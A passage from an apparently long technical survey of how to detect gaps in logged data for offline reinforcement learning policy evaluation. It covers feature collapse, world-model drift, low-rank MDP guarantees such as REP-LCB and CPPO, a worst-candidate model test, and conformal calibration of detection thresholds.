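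Held-out records can also be used to learn where a model makes mistakes. One method benchmarked in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on 80% of the records and a second network to predict the first one's squared errors on the other 20%. This can reveal errors caused by overfitting. But if the log contains no risky actions, neither part does, so the second network has no examples of the first one's errors on those actions.

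### Features that suit only one policy

A network trained to predict one policy's values can merge two state-action pairs that have the same value for that policy but different values for another policy. This can happen even when the log contains many records of both pairs.

Suppose the running example has a third step, and the safe action at B leads back to A while the risky action leads to C. Under some training policy, the remaining reward is 1 after either action, so merging the two causes no error. The queried policy acts differently at C and earns nothing there, so its value is 1 after the safe action and 0 after the risky one. A regression with the merged features predicts about 0.98 for both, because 490 of the 500 records contain the safe action. The elliptical score of the risky action is again 0.045, although its predicted value is about 0.98 too high.

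Features trained for the queried policy avoid this problem, but they may still be inadequate for evaluating it from a log. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated control problems. They trained a policy on each task with full access to the simulator and took the features from the last hidden layer of its value network, so the features could represent the policy's value function well.

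Each log contained a million records from that policy. Wang and colleagues then added either up to two million records from random behaviour or a million from one of four weaker policies. They chose the best of five regularization strengths using the true errors, which an analyst with only a log couldn't do.

The extra data generally made the estimates worse. The table shows the typical error of one evaluation method, least-squares temporal difference learning, on two simulated robots. The true values averaged about 321 for Hopper and 337 for Walker2d.

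| Random records added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

The other method, which repeats the regression described earlier, was less stable. With data from weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in nine of 24 combinations of task and added policy. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the difference in value between the queried policy and the weaker one, so the estimate was too imprecise to compare them reliably.

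This experiment tests evaluation, not the detection of missing data. Even with two million random records, a third of the log came from the queried policy. The policy's concentrability coefficient was therefore at most about 3, and n/C_π was still a million, so a correct coverage check should have accepted these logs. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked well on them.

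The errors grew because the features didn't support the backward calculation. Each round of regression multiplies the existing error by γL, where L is the fitted linear map from current features to the policy's next-step features (the M̂ used earlier to propagate features). If an eigenvalue of γL has magnitude above 1, errors in that direction grow exponentially. An analyst can compute these eigenvalues from the log and reject an unstable estimate.

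The two earlier remedies, Bellman completeness and data close to what the queried policy would produce, also apply here. The second is strict. In Wang and colleagues' version, the mean square of the next-step features must be less than 1/γ² times that of the logged features in every direction. At γ = 0.99, it can be only about 2% larger.

Random features gave a similar pattern of growing errors, so the problem isn't specific to learned ones. In *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022), features from CURL and SPR, two methods for learning from images, sometimes gave prediction errors that kept growing as the regression continued. Training the features to be approximately Bellman complete and to spread evenly over the log gave more stable results.

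Another response changes the regression instead of the features. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights each record by its density ratio, so the fit is best on the states and actions the queried policy visits. But estimating that ratio requires the coverage the analyst wants to check.

### Simulated runs that drift back to familiar features

Many models of image data predict the next feature vector, or code, instead of the next image, so a simulated run is a sequence of codes. Because models tend to predict states that resemble their training data, they may follow an unfamiliar code with more familiar ones, whatever the real environment would do.

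Suppose a code starts at a distance of 1 from the logged codes, the model halves this distance at every step, and the detector's threshold is 0.1. After four steps the distance is about 0.06, so the detector stops flagging the run, even though the real system might have moved further from the data.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested for this behaviour in the recurrent state space model, which the Dreamer family of learning agents uses. They trained two versions on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next code, and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty score.

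For each training run, they chose ten starting states with very low disagreement and ten with very high disagreement, and simulated ten 50-step runs from each. They then took the same actions in the true simulator and compared the predicted and actual positions of the robot's body.

From the unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, even though the position error kept growing. From familiar states, the error also grew while disagreement stayed low. The models predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, perhaps because the familiar codes came largely from successful behaviour. When the model received a real observation at every step, its predictions of position and reward were much more accurate.

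Disagreement fell partly because of the selection, since states chosen for extreme disagreement would tend to be followed by less extreme ones even without any drift. The stronger evidence is that the score returned to normal while the predictions got worse. The position error also includes mistakes by the network that translates codes into positions. The direct evidence for an attraction towards familiar codes is a set of two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues call qualitative. They studied agents that collect their own data, so the size of the effect with a fixed log is still unknown.

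Berger and colleagues found that disagreement was informative about individual steps, so stopping each simulated run at its first flag, as the exit calculation does, prevents some of the error. But a run that moves away from the truth through many small errors may never trigger a flag.

Comparing predictions with real observations would reveal such errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this comparison to make a robot more cautious while it runs. In one test, Cao and Bansal trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement stayed low everywhere, but the difference between predicted and observed codes rose as soon as the car entered the area.

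An analyst with only a fixed log has no observations from the queried policy, so they can only replay the actions of held-out episodes in the model and compare the predicted codes with the codes of the recorded observations. This measures how fast the model drifts under the behaviour policy, and large drift is a useful warning. But the test gives little information about what happens after an action missing from the log.

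### Remedies and their costs

No single change to training fixes all four problems.

| Remedy | Helps with | Doesn't fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint that preserves distances | Collapse, merging of pairs with equal values | Reuse of records, drift | Can reduce accuracy on new data |
| Reconstruction or next-state loss | Features that suit one policy | Collapse of unlogged differences, reuse of records, drift | Features include irrelevant detail |
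| Frozen general-purpose encoder | Reuse of records in learning features, features that suit one policy | Collapse of details it never learned, drift | May omit what the task needs |
| Several separately trained encoders | Collapse that occurs in only some of them | Collapse common to all, reuse of records, drift | More computation and false alarms |
| Separate records for learning and scoring | Reuse of records | Collapse, features that suit one policy, drift | Fewer records for each fit |

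#### Preserving distances

A distance-preserving constraint requires the distance between two feature vectors to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between their inputs. The usual method relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If moving the input by some distance changes each correction by at most α times that distance, with α below 1, then m blocks together satisfy

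(1 − α)^m ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^m ‖x − x′‖,

where h is the whole feature map. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) uses this bound, and enforces it through spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

The lower limit prevents exact merging but becomes weak in deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, a distance of 1 between two inputs may shrink to 0.001. In the running example, a difference that small between the safe and risky actions would leave the risky action's score at 0.045 with λ = 1. The risky action could therefore still be falsely accepted, just as it would be if the two actions merged completely.

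Such constraints have had mixed results in practice. Charpentier and colleagues found that they reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs on simple image tasks but not significantly on harder ones, and they worsened predictions on images with changed colours or added noise. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) found that spectral normalization made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. For an ordinary network, the AUC for detecting house numbers was 94.5% without it and 94.1% with it. But that test allowed each layer to stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3, which is too loose for the lower limit to apply.

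An older alternative, from a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, penalizes the network if a slight change in the input changes its output too little or too much. In their experiments, penalizing only large changes wasn't enough. They also concede that the two-sided penalty works better than the mathematics would suggest, because an output can respond to one direction of change while ignoring many others. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a larger network with this penalty failed to train well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

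The most encouraging result comes from Wizgall and colleagues, who tested 17 methods on 13 tables of real inputs with artificial outcomes, where the correct uncertainty was known. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process was one of the two most accurate methods. It estimates uncertainty from limited data using what is essentially a squared elliptical score, calculated from random transformations of distance-preserving features. But most of the methods failed to account for systematic errors in their own predictions, and the benchmark didn't include images or sequences of decisions.

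That method can miss gaps in large logs. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on data with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 records, its uncertainty was high inside the gap. With a million, its uncertainty there was about as low as where it had data, because when the number of features is fixed, enough records elsewhere determine the weight of every feature. The same problem affects any elliptical score with a fixed number of features. Their own method avoids it by comparing inputs with a set of representative points.

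Fang and colleagues instead train the planning vectors to have the same relative distances as features from inside the encoder. This raised the AUC for predicting failure from 0.44 to 0.75 on the block-pushing task, and to 0.64 and 0.69 on the other two. The complete method also increased the planner's success rate from 58% to 74% on a navigation task, and by 3 to 6 percentage points on the others. But the encoder's features are learned from the log, so matching these distances cannot restore a difference that the encoder has already removed.

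#### Reconstruction and next-state losses

Training a network to reproduce its input or predict the next state can preserve information that one policy's values don't need. In the running example, a next-state loss would separate the safe and risky actions if they led to different states in the log. This difference would affect one in a thousand second-step predictions if the log had ten risky records, and none if it had no risky records.

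Charpentier and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss didn't prevent collapse. It brought small improvements on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-100. It also doesn't prevent drift, since the models in *Biased Dreams* drifted even though they learned to reconstruct images as well as to predict codes.

Reconstruction error isn't a safe substitute for a feature-based score either. As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, a sufficiently flexible network can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs accurately, so a low error doesn't mean the log contains similar inputs.

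#### Frozen encoders

An encoder trained on a large external collection and then frozen cannot adapt to the outcomes in the log. This avoids learning features from the same records used to score them, as long as the analyst adds no further trained layers before computing Λ.

Fang and colleagues compared their method with a planner that uses DINOv2, a frozen image encoder trained on about 142 million pictures. They split the test episodes into a more familiar and a less familiar half, based on how far the true states were from the training data. The table shows the success rates.

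| Task and half | Frozen encoder | Fang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, more familiar | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| Navigation, less familiar | 98.2% | 61.0% |
| Block pushing, more familiar | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Block pushing, less familiar | 34.4% | 47.6% |

The frozen encoder was far better at navigation, but on block pushing it lost more accuracy in less familiar states. These figures measure planning, so they don't show how well either set of features reveals missing data.

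Charpentier and colleagues tested how pretraining an encoder affects detection, although they continued to train the encoder afterwards. Pretraining on ImageNet, rather than starting from random weights, raised detection scores on CIFAR-100 from 86% to 89% for one method and from 80% to 90% for another. The gain depended on the quality and amount of pretraining data. Pretraining on a tenth of CIFAR-100 made detection worse than no pretraining.

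Features from a general-purpose encoder can also lack information that matters for control. A single photograph of a car doesn't show its speed, so features from one frame would not distinguish a sharp turn at parking speed from the same turn at motorway speed. The analyst would need to add the speed, or features from several frames. Simulated runs may drift with a frozen encoder too, because the analyst still has to fit a model of how the features change.

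#### Several encoders

Training several encoders from different starting weights helps if some keep a difference that others lose. The analyst can compute the elliptical score with each encoder and use the highest. If each of five encoders independently had a 50% chance of merging the two actions, all five would merge them only about 3% of the time.

The encoders are unlikely to be independent, though, because they all learn from the same log with the same loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its uncertainty was high only along the boundary between the groups and low everywhere else, including far from any data. Li and colleagues also conclude that ensembles don't solve the problem they describe, since training doesn't push any member to learn the missing distinction.

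Using the highest score also increases false alarms. If each of five encoders wrongly flags 1% of covered pairs, and the errors are independent, the combined check flags about 5%.

#### Keeping the action out of the encoder

When there are only a few actions, the analyst can keep the features from merging them without changing the training. The encoder produces a vector ψ(s) from the state alone, and each action gets its own block of coordinates. The feature vector φ(s, a) contains ψ(s) in the block for action a and zeros in all the others.

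Λ then has a separate block for each action. If the log contains no risky actions, the corresponding block is λI, and the risky action scores ‖ψ(s)‖/√λ. With vectors of length 1 and λ = 1, this score is 1 in every state, however the encoder was trained. But nothing learned about one action carries over to another, so the log must contain enough records of each. With 20 actions and 100 state features, it must cover 2,000 coordinates.

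This only keeps actions distinct from each other. If the encoder gives the unlogged state C the same vector as A, every action well covered at A will also appear well covered at C.

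## What can still be guaranteed with learned features

A low elliptical score computed from learned features guarantees nothing by itself, because training may have removed the difference that matters. Theorists have proved guarantees for learned features by also assuming that the dynamics have a simple hidden structure and that the analyst has a list of candidate feature maps that includes a correct one.

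### Low-rank dynamics with unknown features

The low-rank dynamics that FORC assumes have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ*(s, a), μ*(s′)⟩.

In the earlier machine example, φ*(s, a) holds the probability of each hidden condition, and μ*(s′) holds the probability of the sensor reading s′ under each condition. Pessimistic value iteration requires the analyst to know φ*, and FORC in its basic form requires μ*. Here the analyst knows neither, but has a class Φ of candidates that contains φ* and, for most methods, a class Ψ that contains μ*. Each pair of candidates, one from Φ and one from Ψ, is a complete model of the dynamics, and ℳ is the set of these models.

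*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) notes that most earlier theory assumes the features are known. The paper studies a harder case, in which a learner must find the features and also keep its policy within given constraints.

Bellman completeness can hold even when φ* is unknown. If the reward is also linear in φ*, every backward step gives a linear function of φ*. Jiang and Xie point out that the set of all functions that are linear in some candidate map is therefore Bellman complete. However, the analyst can't measure coverage without knowing φ*.

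The simplest remedy is to join all the candidate vectors end to end. The combined vector contains φ* as one block, so the dynamics are linear in the combined vector and the guarantees for known features apply. With the same λ, its elliptical score is at least as high as any single candidate's. But with 1,000 candidates of ten features each, the vector has 10,000 coordinates. Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* that the number of records required with this approach grows as a power of the number of candidates.

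Better methods need a number of records that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 7 for 1,000 candidates. Modi and colleagues add that no method can also keep the number of records needed logarithmic in the number of actions. The bounds for these methods therefore contain a factor that grows when the behaviour policy rarely takes some action.

### Pessimism with a learned penalty

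REP-LCB is a method by Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*. It treats the learned features as if they were the true ones:

1. Among all models in ℳ, find the one that makes the logged next states most probable. Call it P̂ and its feature map φ̂.
2. Compute Λ̂ = λI + Σ_i φ̂_i φ̂_iᵀ from the log.
3. Give each state-action pair the penalty b̂(s, a) = min(α√(φ̂ᵀΛ̂⁻¹φ̂), 2).
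4. Find the policy π̂ with the highest value in P̂ when the reward is r − b̂.

Someone who wants to judge a given policy can skip the search and evaluate that policy in the same penalized model.

The guarantee assumes that the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the analyst knows the rewards and the starting distribution. A single behaviour policy must have produced the log, with a probability of at least 1/ω for every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison policy π then satisfies

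V^π − V^π̂ ≤ c · ωd²/(1 − γ)² · √(C\*_π ln(|ℳ|/δ) / n).

Here V^π is the true value of π, c is an unspecified constant, and C\*_π is the relative condition number computed with the true features φ*.

In the running example, the behaviour policy takes the risky action at B with probability 0.02, so ω is 50. Suppose d = 3, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, and the analyst has 100 candidate models. For an error of 0.1, the bound requires about 1.5 trillion records times C\*_π, which is too many for planning a study. The bound is still useful because it shows that learning the features adds only a factor logarithmic in the number of models, and that the logged data must cover the policy only in terms of φ*, not in terms of every candidate.

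### Accuracy on average and accuracy at a point

When the analyst knows φ*, the fitted and true transition probabilities are both linear in φ*, so their difference is too. The error at any state-action pair is then at most a constant times that pair's elliptical score, which justifies a threshold on individual scores.

With learned features, the difference is μ̂ᵀφ̂ − μ*ᵀφ*. Its two terms use different feature vectors, so a low score under φ̂ does not bound the error that comes from φ*. The earlier bound on the average squared error of a model fitted by maximum likelihood still holds, and it equals a constant times ln(|ℳ|/δ)/n. The error f(s, a) is the sum of the absolute differences between the fitted and true next-state probabilities.

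With the numbers above, 20,000 records and a constant of 1, the average squared error is at most 0.00038. The safe action at B makes up about 2.5% of the records, so its error f is at most about 0.12. The risky action makes up 0.05%, so its error is at most 0.87. However, if φ̂ merges the two actions, they receive the same penalty.

The penalty still bounds the error in total, for a reason that matters to anyone who wants to use it for detection. In the learned model, the next-state distribution is linear in φ̂(s, a). The average error at the next step is therefore also linear in φ̂(s, a), whatever the policy does there:

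E[f(s′, a′)] = φ̂(s, a)ᵀv,

where v is a vector that depends on the policy but not on s or a. The log limits the size of v, because the fitted model is accurate on average over the logged next states, and the factor ω allows for actions that the log rarely contains. So the score of one pair limits the error at the pairs that come after it.

Adding this up over a run, Uehara and colleagues prove that, for every policy at once,

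value in the penalized model − true value ≤ c√(ω ln(|ℳ|/δ) / ((1 − γ)n)).

With the same numbers as before, the right-hand side is 0.44.

Stopping a simulated run at the first pair with a high learned score has no such justification. In the running example, the limit on the error at the risky action depends on the score of going right at A and on ω, which is 50 because only one in 50 logged actions at B is risky. It does not depend on the risky action's own score. If the behaviour policy never took the risky action, ω would be infinite and the guarantee would disappear. The behaviour policy's action probabilities would therefore reveal the gap in coverage even if the features φ̂ had collapsed and gave the action a low score of 0.045.

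An analyst can therefore in principle compute a lower bound on a queried policy's value without knowing any coverage coefficient, but in practice the bound is very loose. In the theory, α is a constant times √((ω + d²)γ ln(|ℳ|/δ)), which makes α about 20 here, and λ is about 23. With these values and merged features, the penalty for either action at B is about 0.88, while the reward for the whole run can't exceed 1.

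### From learned penalties to true coverage

A lower bound is useful only if it isn't too low, so the penalty should stay small for policies that the log covers. To show that it does, Uehara and colleagues have to replace the learned features with the true ones. The argument has four steps.

1. The shortfall of π̂ against a comparison policy π is at most the average penalty plus the average model error that π would encounter in the true environment, each multiplied by a factor for the horizon, plus a small remainder.
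2. In the true environment, the next-step average of any function is linear in φ*. The average penalty under π is therefore at most

   E_π[√(φ*ᵀΛ\*⁻¹φ*)] · √(nωE_D[b̂²] + 4λd),

   plus a small remainder, where Λ* is the regularized covariance of the true features, E_π averages over the occupancy of π, and E_D averages over the data.
3. The sum of the squared scores of all n logged records never exceeds d, so nE_D[b̂²] is at most about α²d.
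4. By the definition of the relative condition number, E_π[√(φ*ᵀΛ\*⁻¹φ*)] is at most √(C\*_π d/n).

The model error in the first step goes through the same conversion, using the accuracy of the fitted model on the log.

Step 3 holds for every feature map. Even a map that gave all pairs the same vector would easily satisfy it, since n equal vectors of length 1 have squared scores of 1/(n + λ) each. The learned features can therefore be eliminated from the argument without showing that they are adequate. The queried policy then enters only through C\*_π, which depends on two things the analyst doesn't have, φ* and the policy's true occupancy.

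Substituting the learned features φ̂ for the true features φ* doesn't help. Suppose the log contains no risky actions and φ̂ merges them with the safe ones. The behaviour policy reaches B in 5% of episodes, so the risky policy's relative condition number at the second step is about 20 under φ̂, but it is infinite under a true map that separates the two actions. In Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's terms, the guarantee is unverifiable.

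Uehara and colleagues also derive an error bound for an earlier method if it searched over all functions that are linear in some candidate map. The bound contains the largest relative condition number over all the candidates, including maps that fit the log badly. The error also falls only with the fifth root of n, so halving it takes 32 times as many records instead of four times as many. The analyst can't compute this more cautious coefficient either, because it depends on the true occupancy.

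### Learned density features

Clipped occupancies avoid the problem because their error bound contains no coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues extend FORC to the case where μ* is unknown but belongs to a finite class Υ of candidate density features. At each step, the method searches over functions built from any candidate in Υ instead of from a known μ*. It needs no candidates for φ* and never fits a full model of the dynamics.

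The required number of episodes is the same as with known density features, except that log(|Υ|/δ) replaces log(1/δ). At δ = 0.05, a million candidates require about 5.6 times as many episodes as a single one.

The missing-mass test described for known density features therefore remains valid, no matter how poorly the log covers the queried policy. This is the most directly useful for detection of the guarantees for learned features discussed here.

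It also resists one failure that affects learned scores. FORC decides whether to clip an action from the behaviour policy's probability of taking it, not from a learned vector. If the behaviour policy never takes the risky action at B, the clipped probability of that action is 0, even if every feature map in use gives it the same vector as the safe action.

The test fails if Υ lacks the right density features. In the three-step variant of the running example, suppose the log contains ten risky actions that all led to C, and the other 9,990 episodes reached A. The queried policy always reaches C, so its density ratio there is 1,000. With all thresholds at 50, the correct missing mass after the third step is 0.95.

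Now suppose that every candidate in Υ treats A and C as one group, with C always making up 0.1% of it. The ten relevant records have a weight of 1,000 and the others have 0, but the regression can fit only one number to the whole group, the average weight of 1. The estimated occupancy then equals the data distribution. Nothing exceeds a threshold, and the estimated missing mass is 0.

The analyst can detect this particular error from the log, because the regression predicts weights at logged next states and can be tested against held-out records. In those records, the weights average 1,000 for episodes that reach C and 0 for those that reach A, but the fitted function is 1 for both. The analyst has to examine C separately, though, because a check that used the same merged features would not reveal the error.

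If the analyst has to fit the behaviour policy with a neural network, feature collapse can occur in that network too. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes the safe action at B, but the network maps B to the same features as states where the policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. A queried policy that takes the risky action 10% of the time at B then appears to match the behaviour policy exactly. Each safe record at B gets an action weight of 0.9/0.9 = 1 instead of 0.9, which hides a missing mass of 0.1.

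### Keeping every model that fits

REP-LCB uses one model, although several may fit the log equally well. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) proposes CPPO, which finds the best-fitting model P̂ and retains every model in ℳ whose squared total variation distance from P̂, averaged over the log, is below a tolerance of order ln(|ℳ|/δ)/n. As in the earlier value intervals, the lower bound is the policy's lowest value in any retained model. A second version selects models by their likelihood instead, which is usually easier to calculate.

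For low-rank dynamics, the error bound again contains C\*_π, but its other factors are smaller. For REP-LCB, the dimension d and the rarity of actions multiply the required number of records by ω²d⁴, which is 202,500 in the running example with d = 3. For CPPO, the multiplier is at most ω_π d, or 150 in the example, where ω_π is the largest ratio between the queried policy's probability of an action and the behaviour policy's.

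Uehara and Sun also define a coverage coefficient that counts only the errors a candidate model could make. It is the largest ratio, over all models P′ in ℳ, of the squared distance between P′ and the true model under the queried policy to the same distance under the data. The coefficient never exceeds C_π, and visiting an unlogged pair does not raise it if all candidates agree about that pair.

These coefficients also depend on the unknown true model, but the analyst can work around this by treating each retained model in turn as if it were true.

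### The worst-candidate test

For a queried policy, the test has four steps:

1. Calculate the total log-likelihood of the logged next states under every model in ℳ.
2. Keep each model whose log-likelihood is within ln(|ℳ|/δ) of the highest.
3. For each model kept, simulate the queried policy in that model, score each pair with that model's own features, and record the exit probability.
4. Use the highest exit probability as the verdict.

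The cut-off in step 2 keeps the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. For any other model, the ratio of its likelihood to the true model's has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds |ℳ|/δ with probability at most δ/|ℳ|. By a union bound over the models, the probability that any model's likelihood exceeds the true model's by more than the cut-off allows is at most δ.

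If the true model is among those kept, one of the simulations uses the true dynamics and the true features. The highest exit probability across the simulations is then at least as high as the one under the true model. This bound doesn't need the earlier allowance of Hε for errors in a fitted model, although simulation error remains.

This example reuses the three-step variant, but the log now contains no risky actions and about 500 safe ones at B. The safe action leads to A. ℳ contains two models that differ only in their predictions for the risky action.

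| | Merging map | Separating map |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state after the risky action | A | C |
| Log-likelihood of the log | equal | equal |
| Elliptical score of the risky action (λ = 1) | 0.045 | 1 |
| Exit probability at a threshold of 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximum likelihood can't choose between these models, so a check based on a single fitted model accepts or rejects the queried policy depending on how the software breaks the tie. The worst-candidate test keeps both models and rejects the policy because its highest exit probability is 1. Both models give an exit probability of 0 for the policy that goes right and then takes the safe action, so the test accepts that one. If the merging map is correct, rejecting the queried policy is a false alarm, but any test that used the same log to avoid it would also wrongly accept the policy when the map is wrong.

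Relevant records rule out wrong candidates quickly. Suppose the merging map predicts that both actions lead to C 10% of the time, but the risky action actually leads to C half the time, as the separating map predicts. Each risky record then lowers the merging model's log-likelihood relative to the true model's by 0.51 on average. With two models and δ = 0.05, the cut-off is 3.7, so about seven risky records are enough. At that point, the separating map still gives the risky action a score of about 0.35, and the test continues to reject the policy until the log contains about 100 risky records.

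### When all candidates accept and disagree

Candidates can predict different outcomes even when the score is low under every one of them. Suppose a delivery robot's log contains 500 trips with a light load on dry floors, where it slipped 1% of the time, and 500 trips with a heavy load on wet floors, where it slipped 20% of the time. A candidate map that represents only the floor fits this log exactly as well as one that represents only the load.

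The queried policy carries light loads on wet floors. The log contains 500 relevant records under either map, but the predicted slip rate is 20% under the floor map and 1% under the load map. Both maps give a score of 0.045, so the worst-candidate test accepts the policy. This is correct in the sense that the log covers the policy in terms of the true features, whichever they are, but the analyst still doesn't know how often the robot will slip.

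The theorem for CPPO excludes this case because the behaviour policy never carried a light load on a wet floor, so ω_π is infinite. An analyst can detect the case by comparing the retained models' predictions, and should accept a policy only if the models give low exit probabilities and agree closely enough along its simulated runs. Uehara and Sun's coefficient, calculated with each retained model in turn as the truth, is infinite here because the two models differ at the queried pair but agree throughout the log. Joining the two maps end to end also detects it, because the combined vector of the queried pair has a score of about 1.

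### Cost and the choice of candidates

With 1,000 candidates for φ* and 1,000 for μ*, ℳ contains a million models. If the worst-candidate test simulates each model 10,000 times, it could take ten billion runs. REP-LCB needs only one maximum-likelihood fit and one round of planning, so Uehara and colleagues prefer it to CPPO even though REP-LCB has a looser bound.

An analyst who has candidates only for φ* can avoid some of this work. The expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the true map φ*, so Modi and colleagues look for a candidate map that linearly predicts a whole class of such functions. When the candidates can be listed one by one, the search reduces to calculating eigenvectors. The guarantee for the complete method depends on collecting new data, but the linearity check can also be used on a fixed log to rule out maps that contradict the records.

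There are too many possible neural networks to list, so the analyst would have to search for one that fits the log almost as well as the best network and gives the queried policy a high exit probability. As with value intervals, the search may miss the networks with the most extreme values. The highest exit probability it finds can therefore justify rejecting the policy but not accepting it. The same is true when the analyst instead trains a handful of networks separately.

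The result also depends on which candidate maps the analyst includes. If ℳ contains, for every unlogged pair, a map that separates that pair from all others, the test rejects every policy that visits an unlogged pair often enough to exceed the tolerance. The features then add nothing to a count of records. If ℳ contains only maps that merge the risky and safe actions, the test accepts the risky policy even though the log has no records of the risky action. The test can therefore accept a policy that visits unlogged pairs that often only if the analyst has excluded some maps in advance, and the analyst can't use the log to check whether excluding them was right.

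Real dynamics are unlikely to match any candidate exactly. Steier describes work on processes that are only approximately low-rank, where existing algorithms have an additional error that more data doesn't remove. In the worst-candidate test, a small mismatch becomes a problem as the log grows, because the log-likelihood that a model loses through its errors is proportional to n, while the cut-off of ln(|ℳ|/δ) stays the same. Suppose one model is nearly right at every pair, but its log-likelihood is 0.001 lower per record than that of a rival that fits the logged pairs slightly better but merges the risky action with the safe one. With 100 models and δ = 0.05, the test discards the better model after about 7,600 records and keeps the rival, which hides the gap in coverage.

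## Setting and validating the threshold

Turning a score into a decision about a policy takes two cut-offs. The first is a threshold on the score, and a simulated run of the queried policy stops at the first state-action pair above it. The second is the largest share of runs that can stop before the policy is rejected. This check can raise a false alarm by rejecting a policy that the log covers, or make a false acceptance by passing one that it doesn't. Every log contains examples for measuring false alarms, but the analyst has to create examples to measure false acceptances.

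### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out data without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Suppose an analyst keeps 199 logged trajectories out of training, computes one score for each, and uses the 190th smallest score as the threshold. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

The proof only requires the 200 trajectories to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. The new trajectory's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the 190th smallest of the other scores only if its rank is 191 or higher, which has probability 10/200. For N other trajectories and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest of their scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.

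The "+ 1" matters when there are few trajectories. With 20 trajectories and α = 0.05, the formula sets the threshold at the largest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. The ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, which gives 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore treats its stated level as approximate.

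The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. For a particular set of 199 trajectories, the rate will usually be between about 2% and 8%. With 30 trajectories and a target of 10%, the range is about 2% to 22%.

The analyst must not use the held-out trajectories to train the features, the dynamics model or the detector, and should score them in the same way as the queried policy's runs. If those runs are simulated, this means replaying the held-out actions in the dynamics model and scoring the resulting states, because simulated states can drift towards those in the training data and score lower than recorded states.

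### One score per trajectory

A threshold that 5% of individual steps exceed is far too strict, because false alarms add up over a run. If steps were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of 50-step runs. Real steps depend on each other, so the true figure could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

Calibrating on the highest score in each trajectory solves this problem, because the 5% then applies to the whole run. Only the trajectories have to be exchangeable, so neighbouring steps can be alike. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) compares the two approaches for predictions of human movement. Separate thresholds for each joint and time step hold only for that joint and step, whereas a single threshold set from the maximum holds for the entire predicted motion.

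Longer runs have more chances to produce a high score, so the calibration trajectories should be as long as the simulated runs. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) trims its videos to equal length for a similar reason.

A constant threshold can be too lenient early in a run if scores normally rise as prediction errors accumulate. *Foresight* (2026) uses a threshold that changes with the step t:

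δ_t = μ_t + q̂σ_t,

where μ_t is the average score at step t in the calibration trajectories and σ_t measures the spread around it. To find q̂, the method computes the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t in each trajectory, where s_t is the score, and takes the 1 − α quantile of these maxima. Using the same trajectories for the average and for the quantile slightly undermines the guarantee, because a new trajectory has no influence on the average. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) avoids this by using separate sets of trajectories.

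One drawback of the maximum is that a single noisy step can determine a trajectory's score. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that it led to high thresholds and many missed detections, so they use the 95th percentile of each trajectory's scores instead. Their guarantee therefore allows up to 5% of the steps in a normal trajectory to exceed the threshold, which is two steps in a run of 50. An analyst who uses this threshold can't stop a run at its first flag, and in a 50-step run would have to wait for the third.

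### Why calibration says nothing about false acceptance

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) emphasizes that the conformal guarantee holds for any score. A detector that gave every trajectory a random score would satisfy it, flagging 5% of covered runs but accepting 95% of uncovered ones. The guarantee would also hold if the features merged the risky and safe actions at B.

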